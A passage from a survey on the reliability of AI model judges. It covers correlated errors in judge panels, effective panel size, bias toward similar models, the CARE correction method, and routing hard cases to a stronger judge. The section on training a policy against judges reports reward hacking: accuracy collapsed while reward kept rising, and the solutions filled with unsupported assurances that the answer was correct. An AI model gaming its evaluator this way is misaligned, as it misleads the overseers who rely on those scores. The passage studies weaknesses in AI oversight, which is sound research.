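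These shared errors also bias a judge's estimate of another model's accuracy. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model, it marks that answer as correct. In the same study, judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and they underestimated stronger models because they failed to identify correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each judge and each model by how much more their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions agreed than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with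 an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions.

This matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy and the judge may come from the same model family. The judge would then tend to reward the policy's mistakes even before any optimization against it.

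### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones under the effective-size formula given earlier. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

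The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. (A developer would need labeled examples to know which member that is.)

Disagreement among the judges still helped to find errors. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. A developer who sent every disputed item to a person would catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to send 68% of the items and would miss the 29 errors where the judges were unanimous.

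Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways. Keeping only the best judge from each family also lowered the effective number, from 2.2 to 1.9.

Some of this correlation comes from the items. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random from the 100 collected and estimated an effective panel size of only 4.0 to 5.8, even though the draws are independent for any given item. The estimate is below ten because many people differ from the majority at once on an ambiguous item. An effective size of 2.2 out of nine is still poor, but it should be compared with about half of nine rather than with nine.

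Later studies measured other panels of judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a labeling system for online shops, combined several models and prompts into 21 judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of sentence pairs that Kohli used. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with leading commercial ones on preference data.

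| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | – | 2.0–2.2 |
| 5 small open models with 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 commercial and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

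A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, but adding more judges of the same kind brings little. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the votes of 32 models matched the split of opinion among people. The models matched it about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 4.0 people.

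Choosing different members worked better. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, Li and colleagues replaced at most two that duplicated the others with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors considerably more varied.

In Hossain and colleagues' test on RewardBench 2, the three commercial models were each right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Commercial judges from different providers were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as Gemini models were with each other (0.40). The average correlation between a commercial judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Mixing the two groups therefore gave the highest effective number of independent judges, but the three commercial models alone had a more accurate majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%).

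Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of the high correlation among accurate judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs. Their measured accuracy would be 92.3% and their measured error correlation 0.46, because correct judgments on the mislabeled pairs would be counted as errors for all three. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change, but they report this for the small open judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

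In either case, as the paper warns, counting ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations will produce too many significant differences. In one category of its data, a significant difference appeared in 28% of simulated comparisons when votes were counted this way.

### Correcting for what the judges share

Weighting the judges in Kohli's panel by accuracy, or estimating each judge's pattern of errors from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

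Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead try to separate quality from confounders such as length or style that influence many judges at once. For numerical scores, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split this matrix into S − L, where S has few nonzero entries and describes direct links between particular judges, and L describes a small number of hidden influences on many judges.
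3. Take the strongest influence in L as quality and treat the others as confounders.
4. Combine the scores, weighting each judge by its link to the quality factor.

With 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters each, this gave the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. On UltraFeedback, the average error was 0.623, compared with 0.686 for a plain average of the scores and 0.851 for a majority vote. The paper's summary reports the 26.8% reduction from the majority vote, but the reduction from the plain average was 9%.

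Either this version or a second one was best on five of six classification and preference datasets, but neither was reliable on all of them, and a developer without labels would not know which to choose. On a dataset of Reddit preferences, this version was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a plain average and 70% for the second version.

Step 3 is the weak point because it assumes that quality is the strongest thing the judges have in common, and scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If a set of responses varies more in length than in quality, and every judge gives longer responses higher scores, the method could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a few human ratings when the assumption is in doubt. Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit as other voting rules, but did not test them.

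### Training a policy against a panel

The tests above use fixed responses, whereas in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned school mathematics from evaluators' verdicts on its solutions. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with unsupported assurances that the answer had to be correct.

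The four-model panel described earlier (the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models) did not prevent the collapse, even though averaging log-probabilities heavily penalizes outputs that only some of the evaluators rate highly. If three give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the average is −1.16, the same as if all four gave about 0.31. The policy apparently found a higher-scoring solution, since the researchers report that it rediscovered reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators rated highly.

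All four evaluators were small, and stronger ones might have resisted longer. Outside information did help. In a run with a single evaluator, the researchers included the true answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

### Sending hard cases to a stronger judge

The routing method of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, calls DeepSeek-R1 as a judge only for pairs on which a fast reward model is uncertain. The judge takes longer on those pairs than on random ones, but the method still outperformed random selection when running time was taken into account. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9% of pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending a random 24% took 361 seconds and gave 88.2%. The reward model alone took 107 seconds, and sending every pair to the judge took 1,113.

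They then used the combination to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and the reward model compared every pair. If its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaced its prediction. These are the results on three tests of chat quality:

| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
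|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, the most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Routing raised scores by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and about 1 point on AlpacaEval, and it required more than 21,000 calls to a large reasoning model. Xie and colleagues had warned that scores on the same two tests differ by 3 or 4 points between random seeds, so the effect on the policy is much less certain than the effect on benchmark accuracy.

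The method also ignores the judge's uncertainty. Unless DeepSeek-R1 declares a tie, its verdict counts as a large, fixed lead for the winner, even if a second run would have reversed it. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring this uncertainty and sending the hardest cases to human annotators. Neither step would catch a pair that the reward model confidently gets wrong, because that pair is never sent to the judge.
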